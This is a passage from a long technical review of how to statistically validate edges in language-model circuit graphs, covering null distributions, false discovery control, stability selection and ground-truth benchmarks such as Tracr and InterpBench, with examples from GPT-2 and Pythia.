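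The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, run separately on each channel with a target false discovery rate of 5%, selected 1,051 of the 28,512 edges, or 3.7%. With a different robust estimate of the spread, it selected 987 edges, all but one of them among the 1,051. In Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, Wang kept about 7.6% of head edges. The test detects only unusually high coupling, so a pair of heads with unusually low coupling never gets an edge.

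### Whether the 5% can be trusted

The method assumes that real edges are rare in each stratum. Suppose 60% of the pairs in a stratum were real connections with C close to 0.12, and the rest had C close to 0.04. The median would then be close to 0.12, and the real connections would not stand out from it. Nearly every head reads the token embedding, so Wang avoids this problem by not selecting any edges from the embedding.

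The assumption that real edges are rare among head pairs fails if "real" means more aligned than a random rotation would produce, because nearly half the pairs qualify. The assumption is much safer if "real" means exceptional among trained pairs, but a "false" edge is then an ordinary pair, which might still carry information. The 5% doesn't measure how many selected edges the model never uses.

The p-values also assume that the null scores follow a bell curve far from the middle, where the cut-offs for head edges fall (between z = 2.8 and z = 3.2). A bell curve has 0.13% of its values above 3, which would be about 38 of 28,512 null edges. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom looks similar in the middle but has heavier tails. Scaled by its MAD in the same way, it has about 1.2% of its values above 3, which would be about 330 edges, or nearly a third of the map. Wang shows that random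 rotations of one sampled head pair give a distribution close to a bell curve, but the empirical null is the distribution of scores across many different pairs and could have a different shape.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. Each head in the first layer has 396 candidate edges to later heads, all scored from the same output matrix. If that matrix writes in directions that many heads read, many of those scores rise together. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version covers any dependence, but it divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For the 9,504 edges in one channel, this lowers the target from 5% to about 0.5%. In the example with six p-values, Benjamini–Yekutieli would keep only the first edge.

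### Ablating a group of heads from the map

Wang checked the map by ablation. A community-detection algorithm used the selected edges to divide the heads into five groups. One group, with 30 heads, contained the five strongest induction heads. Induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

The test prompt had 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The induction gain is how much better the model predicts tokens in the copy than in the original. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the gain. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

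Ablating the five induction heads alone removed 60.8% of the gain, and ablating the other 25 heads removed 72.9%, so the group contains more of the copying mechanism than those five heads. But the 25 include a head that carries information about the previous token. When that head was left intact, ablating the other 24 removed only 13.5%, while ablating one of their five random control sets removed 36.1%. Much of the group's effect therefore depends on which heads are ablated together.

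The results in other models were more mixed:

| Model | Heads in group | Gain removed | Control with same layers | Control with only heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

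A figure above 100% means the copy became harder to predict than the original. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the group, and Wang doesn't count that result as evidence for the map. The 90.5% for Pythia-2.8B is less of a concern, because the group was so large that the layer-matched controls had to include 222 of the group's own heads.

In GPT-2 small, this is good evidence that the selected edges group heads in a meaningful way. It is much weaker evidence for the 5% figure, because the experiment ablated whole heads rather than individual edges, and a map with far more false edges could have produced a similar group.

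### Strong weights between parts that are never active together

Even an edge that is clearly stronger than chance would produce may have no effect on what the model does. Many of the most extreme virtual weights that Ameisen and colleagues found were interference between features they never saw active together. Suppose feature S is active only on Python code, feature T is active only on French poetry, and the virtual weight between them is 0.9. When S has an activation of 4, it adds 3.6 to T's input, but on code the other inputs may keep T far below its activation threshold.

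Random overlap explains only some interference weights. A million features form about half a trillion pairs, and if their directions were random in 768 dimensions, only about one pair would have a cosine with absolute value above 0.25. Larger overlaps must mostly come from training. Superposition is a likely cause, because two features can overlap with little harm if they never occur together. A better null distribution for the weights wouldn't remove the resulting edges, since they aren't due to chance.

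The analyst needs activations to find out whether a connection is used. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, where random directions would produce essentially none. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between the two neurons' activations in these pairs was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Many of these pairs therefore vary together, although a third component could be driving both neurons.

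Ablation gives more direct evidence. Wang ranked neurons by the strength of their coupling to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for random sets, but ablating the top 100 removed only 0.6%. Ranking by weights found neurons that matter as a group, but not a few strong connections that matter on their own.

### Comparing circuit edges with random edges

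In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test whether a finished circuit is minimal by checking for edges that affect its task score no more than random ones do. They add to the circuit a random path from input to output, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. The changes from 1,000 or 10,000 repetitions form a null distribution, which shows how much an edge that presumably does nothing can change the score by chance.

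The test then removes each of the circuit's edges in turn. The null hypothesis is that removing the edge changes the score more than removing a random edge does in over 90% of comparisons. If the edge has a larger effect than 850 of 1,000 random edges, the evidence against that hypothesis is very strong, and the test calls the edge unnecessary. If it has a larger effect than 890, the p-value is about 0.16 and the edge stays. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of edges in the circuit, and the circuit passes if the test finds no unnecessary edges.

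This rule keeps an edge unless there is evidence against it, whereas the communication map leaves an edge out until there is evidence for it. This makes the test easy to pass when it uses few random edges. With only 20, an edge that beat just 16 of them would stay, because the p-value would be 0.13.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two circuits in transformers compiled from programs passed, as did an induction circuit in a small transformer. The circuits for names and year ranges in GPT-2 small failed. The result for a circuit that completes Python documentation is unclear. The main results list it as passing, but an appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits, and reports that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges differed significantly from random ones.

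Removing the weakest edges, about half of those in the year circuit and about 20% of those in the name circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues had used both circuits as ground truth when they scored ACDC, so some of the edges they counted as correct may do nothing.

Random edges are an imperfect baseline. A random path might pass through a real part of the mechanism that the circuit left out, which would make the comparison too strict. In the documentation circuit, the random edges had almost no effect, so an edge could have a larger effect than they did and still be too weak to matter.

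Shi and colleagues also found that the name and year circuits, taken as a whole, were more faithful than random circuits containing up to about 90% of the model's edges. This is not a demanding test, because if a task needs 50 particular edges, a random selection that keeps each edge with a probability of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of including them all.

### Asking a second model

A pattern could also count as real if training would produce it again. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, use this idea to decide which interactions between input variables to keep from a trained model. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Their method, LENS, trains a discovery model and a confirmation model on separate parts of the data, then uses a third part to test whether the confirmation model reproduces what the discovery model learned.

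For each pair of variables, LENS makes a table of the discovery model's average predictions, then removes the effect each variable has alone. Suppose the predictions are 10 and 12 in the first row and 14 and 20 in the second. Subtracting each cell's row mean and column mean and adding back the overall mean leaves 1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second. These values are the interaction, which has a strength of 1. If the same calculation for the confirmation model leaves 0.8 and −0.8 in the first row and −0.8 and 0.8 in the second, that model reproduces 80% of the interaction. If the two patterns are unrelated, the percentage is close to zero.

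LENS keeps a pair only if its reproduced strength is significantly above a minimum. The minimum is the largest of three quantities: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength across pairs, and 2% of the spread of the model's predictions. The test uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction because all the pairs share the same two models.

LENS can reject strong but unstable interactions. In French motor insurance data, the interaction between a car's age and the driver's region was the fifth strongest of 36 in one discovery model, but the confirmation model reproduced only 3% of it. On synthetic data with three true interactions among 1,225 pairs, LENS with boosted trees returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs.

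Gao and Sun prove that the false discovery rate stays at or below the target as the number of test rows grows. They treat the two trained models as fixed and define a false pair as one whose reproduced strength is below the minimum. The guarantee doesn't rule out mistakes that both models make. When some variables were close copies of others, the boosted-tree version returned the true pair and two pairs of stand-ins in 19 of 20 runs, because both models had learned the same stand-ins.

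The minimum strength mattered far more than the significance level. Raising the significance level from 1% to 20% didn't change any list on the synthetic data. With boosted trees on data without interactions, lowering the minimum strength from 2% to 1% raised the share of runs with a false pair from 6% to about a third. With enough data, almost any nonzero effect becomes significant, so the analyst still has to decide how large an effect is worth keeping. The same would apply to circuit edges measured on thousands of prompts.

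Gao and Sun tested LENS on tables of data, where both models have the same named inputs. Comparing two language models is harder because their heads don't correspond. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but Wang's lists of the five strongest induction heads in each model have no positions in common. An analyst would have to match the heads by function first, and a bad match would look like a failed replication. A connection could also be essential in one model and absent from the other, so a failed replication wouldn't show that the connection was false.

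Replicating edges within one model would be easier. An analyst could choose edges on one set of prompts and test their effects on another, with a minimum effect size and a correction for the number of edges. The nodes would be the same in both sets, so they wouldn't need matching. This would catch edges whose scores depend on the particular sample of prompts. Stability selection, which uses repeated subsampling, has the same aim. For feature graphs, the analyst could train two transcoders on separate text and look for edges that appear with both. That would test whether an edge depends on one transcoder's training, though the features would need matching. The LENS guarantee wouldn't automatically apply to either kind of replication.

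### Choosing the null

Shuffling the data gives another kind of null distribution. Shi and colleagues use it to test whether the rest of the model still tracks the full model's performance after they remove a circuit. They pair the two sets of scores by prompt and measure the association, then repeatedly shuffle one set and measure the association again. For the induction circuit, the real association was no stronger than the shuffled ones (p = 0.67). For the name circuit it was stronger (p = 0.01), so information about the task remained outside that circuit. An analyst could test whether an edge's values track the model's answers by shuffling those values across prompts in the same way.

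Each null distribution answers a different question about an edge:

| Compared with | Question | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights or rotations | Has training aligned these two parts? | Parts that are never active together |
| Other trained pairs | Is this pair unusual for its kind? | Unusual pairs that no prompt uses |
| Random edges | Does this edge do more than an arbitrary one? | Tiny effects, if random edges have none |
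| Shuffled data | Does this edge vary with the behaviour? | Edges that track the answer without causing it |
| An independently trained model | Would training produce this edge again? | Artefacts that both models share |

Network scientists use others, such as the disparity filter, which asks whether an edge holds an unusually large share of its node's total weight.

None of these nulls directly tests whether an edge is real in the sense that ablating its source changes its target by more than a stated amount. The analyst would have to measure the ablation effect on new prompts and test whether it exceeds that amount, not just zero. This would take too long for millions of edges but could be practical for a shortlist of a few hundred.

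## How much does the graph change when the analyst's choices change?

An edge can pass any of these tests and still drop out of the graph when the analyst rewords the prompts, samples new ones or moves a threshold. Researchers usually measure such changes with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

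### Changing the prompts

An edge's score is normally an average over a sample of prompts, so it has a sampling error, but studies of circuits seldom report it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested the stability of circuits found by edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradient version, EAP-IG, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them, and changed the corruption and the methods' settings. The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes.

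Some of the variation comes from the model itself. On the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's exact effect on each prompt, without gradients, and found that the effects differed widely between prompts. Estimating the effects with gradients adds error. If an edge's average score is close to the threshold, a small change in that score can then remove the edge from the graph.

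Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's value. Suppose there are two steps between the corrupted and clean prompts, and the edge's value rises from 0 to 2 in the first and stays at 2 in the second. If the gradients are 0.1 and 0.9, EAP-IG gives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, even though the edge's value didn't change in the step with the high gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step, which gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, and CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's.

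Rewording the prompt still changes the graph, even with better scores. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between groups. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

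### Keeping the edges that survive resampling

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) describes a general statistical method for selecting items when the selection changes from sample to sample. The analyst runs the same selection method on many random halves of the data, records how often each item is selected, and keeps the items whose selection frequency reaches a cut-off π. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that 100 half-samples are usually enough. If the analyst tries several settings of the selection method, each item's highest frequency across the settings is compared with π.

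With p possible edges, of which the method selects q on average from each half-sample, the expected number of false edges V that survive satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p).

The bound follows from repeatedly splitting the data into two halves that don't overlap. If the selection method treats all false edges alike and does no worse than guessing, it selects a given false edge from one half with probability at most q/p. The halves are independent, so it selects that edge from both with probability at most (q/p)². An edge selected from 90% of halves must be selected from both halves in at least 80% of the pairs, because the other 10% of halves belong to at most 20% of the pairs. In general, an edge that reaches a cut-off of π must be selected from both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. The probability that a false edge reaches the cut-off is therefore at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1),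 and adding this up over at most p false edges gives the bound.

For a component graph with 32,000 edges, about the size of GPT-2 small's, the bound gives these limits on the expected number of false edges:

| Edges selected from each half-sample | Cut-off of 0.6 | Cut-off of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4 | 1 |
| 640 | 64 | 16 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 100 |

The number of edges selected from each half, q, matters more than the cut-off, because the bound on false edges grows with the square of q. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to include every real item. If a circuit had 1,600 real edges, following that advice would mean accepting up to 100 false ones at a cut-off of 0.9.

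Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on a network of 160 genes, which has 12,720 possible edges. They set the cut-off to limit the expected number of false edges to 30, and the graph hardly changed over most of the range of the tuning parameter. They then shuffled each gene's values separately, which removed every real connection. Stability selection kept very few edges or none, while the ordinary method kept many more.

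The assumption that all false edges are alike is doubtful in a transformer, because a head with large outputs could give high scores to many of its edges, real or not. Its false edges would then be much more likely to survive than other false edges. Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) removed this assumption and the one about guessing, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) explains. But it bounds the number of kept items that the selection method would rarely choose, not the number of false ones, so the bound doesn't cover a false edge that the method chooses from nearly every sample.

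### Choosing a cut-off for edge confidence

Researchers who infer biological networks use a similar procedure. They learn a network from each bootstrap sample of the data and define an edge's confidence as the share of those networks that contain it. The cut-off for keeping an edge is often a round number such as 0.8. *Identifying Significant Edges in Graphical Models of Molecular Networks* (Scutari and Nagarajan, 2011) proposes calculating the cut-off from the confidences instead.

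With unlimited data and a good learning method, every real edge would have a confidence of 1 and every false edge a confidence of 0. Scutari and Nagarajan look for the pattern of this kind that is closest to the observed confidences. They plot the share of edges with confidence below each value from 0 to 1. If a share t of the edges is false, the ideal curve is a flat line at height t, so they choose the t that minimizes the area between that line and the observed curve.

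The example has six possible edges, with confidences of 0.05, 0.22, 0.39, 0.77, 0.89 and 0.94. The best t is 0.5, so the method rejects the three edges with lower confidence and keeps the other three.

The method is a majority vote that keeps the edges appearing in more than half of the networks. The flat line with the smallest area between it and a rising curve always crosses the curve halfway along, at a confidence of 0.5, so the best t is always the share of edges with confidence below 0.5. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would therefore select the same edges, apart from ties, although Scutari and Nagarajan argue that their threshold accounts for how edges depend on each other because they calculate it from all the confidences together.

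A majority vote may still be a good rule. In simulations with three known networks, it had higher recall than cut-offs of 0.70 to 0.95, especially with little data. Scutari and Nagarajan report similar specificity (the share of absent edges that a method correctly rejects) for all the cut-offs, but the majority vote could still have lower precision. In one of the networks, only 46 of the 666 possible edges are true, so a drop of one percentage point in specificity would add about six false edges.

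The cut-off hardly matters when the edge confidences fall into two clear groups. In data on 11 signalling molecules in human cells, any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.9 gave the same network. An analyst can check whether a circuit's edge confidences form two such groups before choosing a cut-off.

### Changing the pruning settings

The pruning thresholds are another choice the analyst could vary. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes one attribution graph many times with the influence rule, using different node and edge thresholds in place of the usual 80% and 98%. Each edge gets an inclusion frequency

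s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / (number of settings).

Edges with a frequency of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges contingent if their frequency is at least 0.5 but below 1, and treats the rest as noise. The procedure adds 5.5% to the running time.

The settings must not be nested. Settings are nested when each one keeps every edge that a stricter one keeps, so the edges common to all of them are just the edges the strictest one keeps. For example, if a strict setting keeps edges a and b, a medium one keeps a, b and c, and a loose one keeps a, b, c and d, the consensus is a and b. With three nested settings, the consensus matched a single setting on all 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Parekh's paper once calls the consensus the "loosest" configuration, but it is the tightest according to the definition and the rest of the paper.

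Parekh avoids this by making one threshold stricter while loosening the other. A node threshold of 60% with an edge threshold of 99% keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while a node threshold of 90% with an edge threshold of 95% keeps more nodes but a smaller share of the edges. With nine settings of this kind, the consensus matched a single setting on only eight of the 50 Gemma prompts and on none of the 20 Llama 3.2 1B prompts.

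The consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. The paper's breakdown lists 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, as present in every graph, and these seem to come from the three nested settings. If so, the 40-fold reduction is only the difference in size between the strictest and loosest settings.

To test whether the consensus matters to the model, Parekh took node activations from a prompt with a different answer, inserted them into the original run and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average results on 20 prompts were:

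| Nodes replaced | Movement towards the other answer | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes in the union (the ceiling) | 34.2 | 100% |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 | 57% |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 | 20% |
| Same number of nodes with matching influence | 1.6 | 5% |

This experiment is good evidence that the consensus nodes affect the answer. It is weaker evidence about the edges, because it replaced whole nodes. Oddly, nodes with matching influence did worse than random ones, even though the pruning rule uses influence to find important nodes.

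An edge's inclusion frequency is a weak guide to its effect. In an analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between inclusion frequency and the estimated effect of ablation was only 0.29. Many ties may have lowered this figure, because an edge in the union can have only three different frequencies. But every setting ranks edges by the same influence scores, so edges with high scores survive more often. In a test with 25 settings, the average influence of edges that survived all of them was about 70 times that of edges that survived only one.

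Parekh does not claim a bound on false discoveries for CIRCUS. The bound for stability selection depends on independent halves of the data, while CIRCUS prunes the same graph with different settings the analyst picked. An error in the raw graph is present every time, so using more settings would not average it out.

### Different edges, same mechanism

If two samples of prompts give different circuits, the model might be using two mechanisms, or the search might be selecting different but equivalent routes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. They took the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition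 that mixed the bands according to how often each word occurs. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition for each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues had no known circuit to help them set ACDC's threshold τ, so they tried 11 values from 0.01 to 0.000001 on the control condition. For each value, they recorded the circuit's size and its KL divergence from the full model, then discarded any value that another one beat on both. If three thresholds give circuits with 10%, 6% and 5% of the edges and divergences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the second is discarded because the third is both smaller and closer to the model. The remaining values form the Pareto frontier, and the analyst still has to choose among them by deciding how much divergence to accept for a smaller circuit. They chose one value per model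 and used it for every condition, so differences between the bands can't come from tuning the threshold separately for each.

The circuits differed a great deal, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the bands:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
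| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the largest model, 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. But a circuit from one sample was almost exactly as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own, with accuracy ratios of 0.99 to 1.02.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that ACDC found for only one band helped that band in particular. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for one band alone. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. The added edges were therefore nearly as useful for other kinds of word as for the kind they were found on. Replacing the model's internal state with its state on a prompt from another band also worked as well as using a prompt from the same band.

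A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule. In these models, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

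But the circuits for different word-frequency bands weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. The pattern mostly reversed in a second task, subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger.

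These results also make Wu and colleagues' conclusion about templates less certain. Circuits with almost no edges in common are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than the moderate overlaps here, but overlap alone can't establish whether the mechanisms are separate. Running the circuit for one template on prompts from the other would be a more direct test.

A strict consensus, which keeps only the edges that appear every time, can delete edges that the circuit needs. If small differences between samples decide which of two redundant edges is kept, each might appear in half of the circuits, and a strict consensus would delete both. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. For a working circuit,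 a majority rule seems much safer than a strict consensus, at least when the samples differ and the model has redundant routes.

### The features left out before pruning begins

A feature graph excludes some edges before the analyst scores any. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, so a feature that narrowly fails to activate has no node or edges, and no later threshold can add them.

A TopK sparse autoencoder makes this cut explicit by scoring every feature, keeping the k highest positive scores as activations and setting the rest to zero. Public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move for the feature to switch between kept and zeroed.

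Suppose k is 2 and three features in the next layer have scores of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49, so the first two are active. Ablating an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.02 and raises the third by 0.01. The scores are now 1.00, 0.48 and 0.50, so the third feature replaces the second in the top two. The second feature's activation falls from 0.50 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 0.50. An ordinary attribution graph predicts a fall of 0.02 for the second feature and has no node for the third.

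Li found that such switches are common. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on neighbouring layers, ablating one active feature changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Smaller interventions caused fewer switches, with a 10% reduction in a feature changing the selection in 19–25% of cases.

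The margin graph predicts the new score of every feature, including the inactive ones, and then applies the TopK rule again. Li measures error relative to the size of the true change, so a prediction of no change has an error of 1. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the median error after ablating one feature was 0.739 for the ordinary graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. With autoencoders that keep every positive score, the ordinary graph's error was 0.075, because activations there move gradually to and from zero instead of jumping. The ordinary graph's error therefore depends heavily on how the dictionary (the learned set of features) selects its active features.

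Better predictions of the features didn't give better predictions of the model's output. Li put the predicted activations back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change the ablation caused. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph did worse than predicting no change at all, which gave an error of 0.237.

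The likely reason is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. When one feature replaces another, the features' combined output changes more than the model's own activations do, and in the real model a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error at its old value, so the excess went through to the output. Many of the switches therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model. An analyst needs the margin graph to know which features will turn on, but the ordinary graph may be better for explaining the output. Li tested this on only one task and one pair of autoencoders.

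### Training the dictionary again

The feature dictionary also depends on its training run. Li trained pairs of autoencoders on the same two layers of Pythia-70M from six random seeds, then tried to rebuild one run's attribution graph from another's.

Matching each feature to at most one feature in the other run reproduced only 22% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its edges. Writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other run reproduced 57%. This is a problem for training two dictionaries and keeping the edges that appear in both, because most features have no single counterpart.

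Dropping inactive features makes the runs look even more different. Li used combinations of features from one run to reproduce the graph of edges between the other run's active features. He reproduced 85% of the graph when he allowed all of the first run's features, but 47% when he allowed only its active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of that drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from features that fall just above the cut-off in one run and just below it in the other.

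Two runs with the same initial weights but a different order of training data had a similar loss, 34 percentage points compared with 38 between seeds. An analyst comparing two published feature graphs may therefore find edges missing only because a feature fell slightly below the threshold.

### Stable errors

Resampling reveals only the errors that change from one sample to the next. If plain edge attribution patching misses an important edge because the output measure has levelled off, it will miss that edge on every sample of similar prompts, so the edge will have a selection frequency of zero and seem reliably unimportant. False positives can be just as stable. If the two effects of S on T in the earlier example cancel on every prompt, the method will still keep the direct edge in every sample.

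Varying more of the analyst's choices helps with some of these errors. Switching to integrated gradients would recover the missed edge, and repeating the analysis with a second dictionary might remove an edge that depends on one training run. But two methods can have the same error. If both freeze attention, for example, trying more prompts, thresholds or dictionaries won't recover effects that depend on changes in attention. To find those, the analyst has to intervene in the original model and let attention change.

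## What can edges be checked against when most of the truth is unknown?

An intervention in the original model shows whether one edge has the effect that the graph gives it. Testing every possible edge this way would give dense ground truth, a true-or-false label for each edge, and precision and recall could then be calculated by counting. Nobody has such labels for an ordinary language model, partly because they would require so many tests. Even with unlimited computing power, an analyst would still have to decide what counts as a true edge.

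### Why a complete set of labels is missing

Checking edges takes less compute than their number suggests. Ablating one feature and rerunning the model gives its total effect on every later feature at once, so a 20-token prompt with 2,000 active features needs about 2,000 runs to cover its roughly one million possible edges. But redundant features show their effects only when ablated together, and testing every pair takes about two million runs. The runs must also be repeated for each new prompt, because different prompts activate different features.

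Whether an edge counts as true can also depend on the ablation. In Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, an edge could be essential under one ablation and unnecessary under another. A list of true edges therefore means little without the ablation, the prompts and the minimum effect used to make it.

In a feature graph, even the nodes can change from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all 12. Features also seemed to get narrower in larger transcoders. An edge into a feature for saying "during" could therefore be real on one prompt and have no counterpart on another.

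The type of transcoder also affects which edges appear in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out real edges if the original model amplifies "Copenhagen" step by step. Labels for the edges of one graph can't simply be reused for the other.

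### Several perfect circuits in one network

Even if the analyst fixes all these choices and calls an edge true when it belongs to the circuit for a behaviour, the label is undefined if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

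One study trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit in isolation, and 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each of these had, on average, about 536 interpretations that treated its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and fitted their activations. In total, there were more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

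XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so matching its outputs is an easy test. Méloux and colleagues also used a stricter test. For each of two algorithms, they looked for neurons that could be carrying it out, and required that swapping values in those neurons have the same effect as swapping the corresponding values in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each algorithm.

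Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. The number fell when they trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

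How much this matters depends on what the label is supposed to mean. In the earlier example of a model with ten identical routes, any selection of one or more routes is a perfect circuit. That makes 1,023 circuits, and each route belongs to 512 of them. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves ten tied. Membership in "the" circuit is therefore undefined and can't serve as ground truth. The analyst can still use measured effects, such as whether ablating a node changes the next node on its route by more than a stated amount, because the other nine routes don't affect that measurement.

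It is unclear how far these numbers from toy networks apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues also leave open whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any of the 85 circuits.

### Models built around a known circuit

Researchers can label every edge if they choose the circuit first and build a model that implements it. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies what each part computes and which earlier results it uses, so the mechanism is known exactly. Researchers still have to choose an ablation to turn that mechanism into edge labels. Compiled models are also inefficient and unlike trained ones, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

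*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits. The researchers replace a component's value with its value on another input and train the model to respond as the original program would. They also train the components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. An earlier version of the procedure, without this requirement, failed to produce the intended circuits.

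On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, an older method that learns a mask. The difference between ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant.

The training that makes the labels exact probably also makes the circuits easier to find. If a backup head compensated for a swapped value, the model would no longer respond as the program does, so training should remove such heads. Each model also carries out only one small algorithm, while a language model runs many through the same components. A threshold that works on these models could therefore be much too strict or too loose for GPT-2.

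*InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on such simple models won't be accurate on large ones. That seems a reasonable way to rule methods out, unless a method appears to fail because its ablation differs from the one used to produce the labels, as happened with the algorithms that Miller and colleagues retested.

### Circuits that researchers worked out by hand

Hand-made circuits come from real language models, so realism is not a concern. Conmy and colleagues used them as references for ACDC's edges and measured the match with ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of reference edges a method keeps at each threshold against the share of other edges it keeps. The area under the curve is the probability that a random reference edge ranks above a random other edge. ACDC was competitive with two older pruning methods, but it failed in some settings, and its results depended on the output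 measure.

ROC curves can make a method look too good when true edges are rare. Suppose a graph has 32,000 edges and the circuit has 100 of them. A method that keeps the whole circuit and 1% of the other edges has an almost perfect point on the curve. But that 1% is 319 edges, so the method's precision is 24%.

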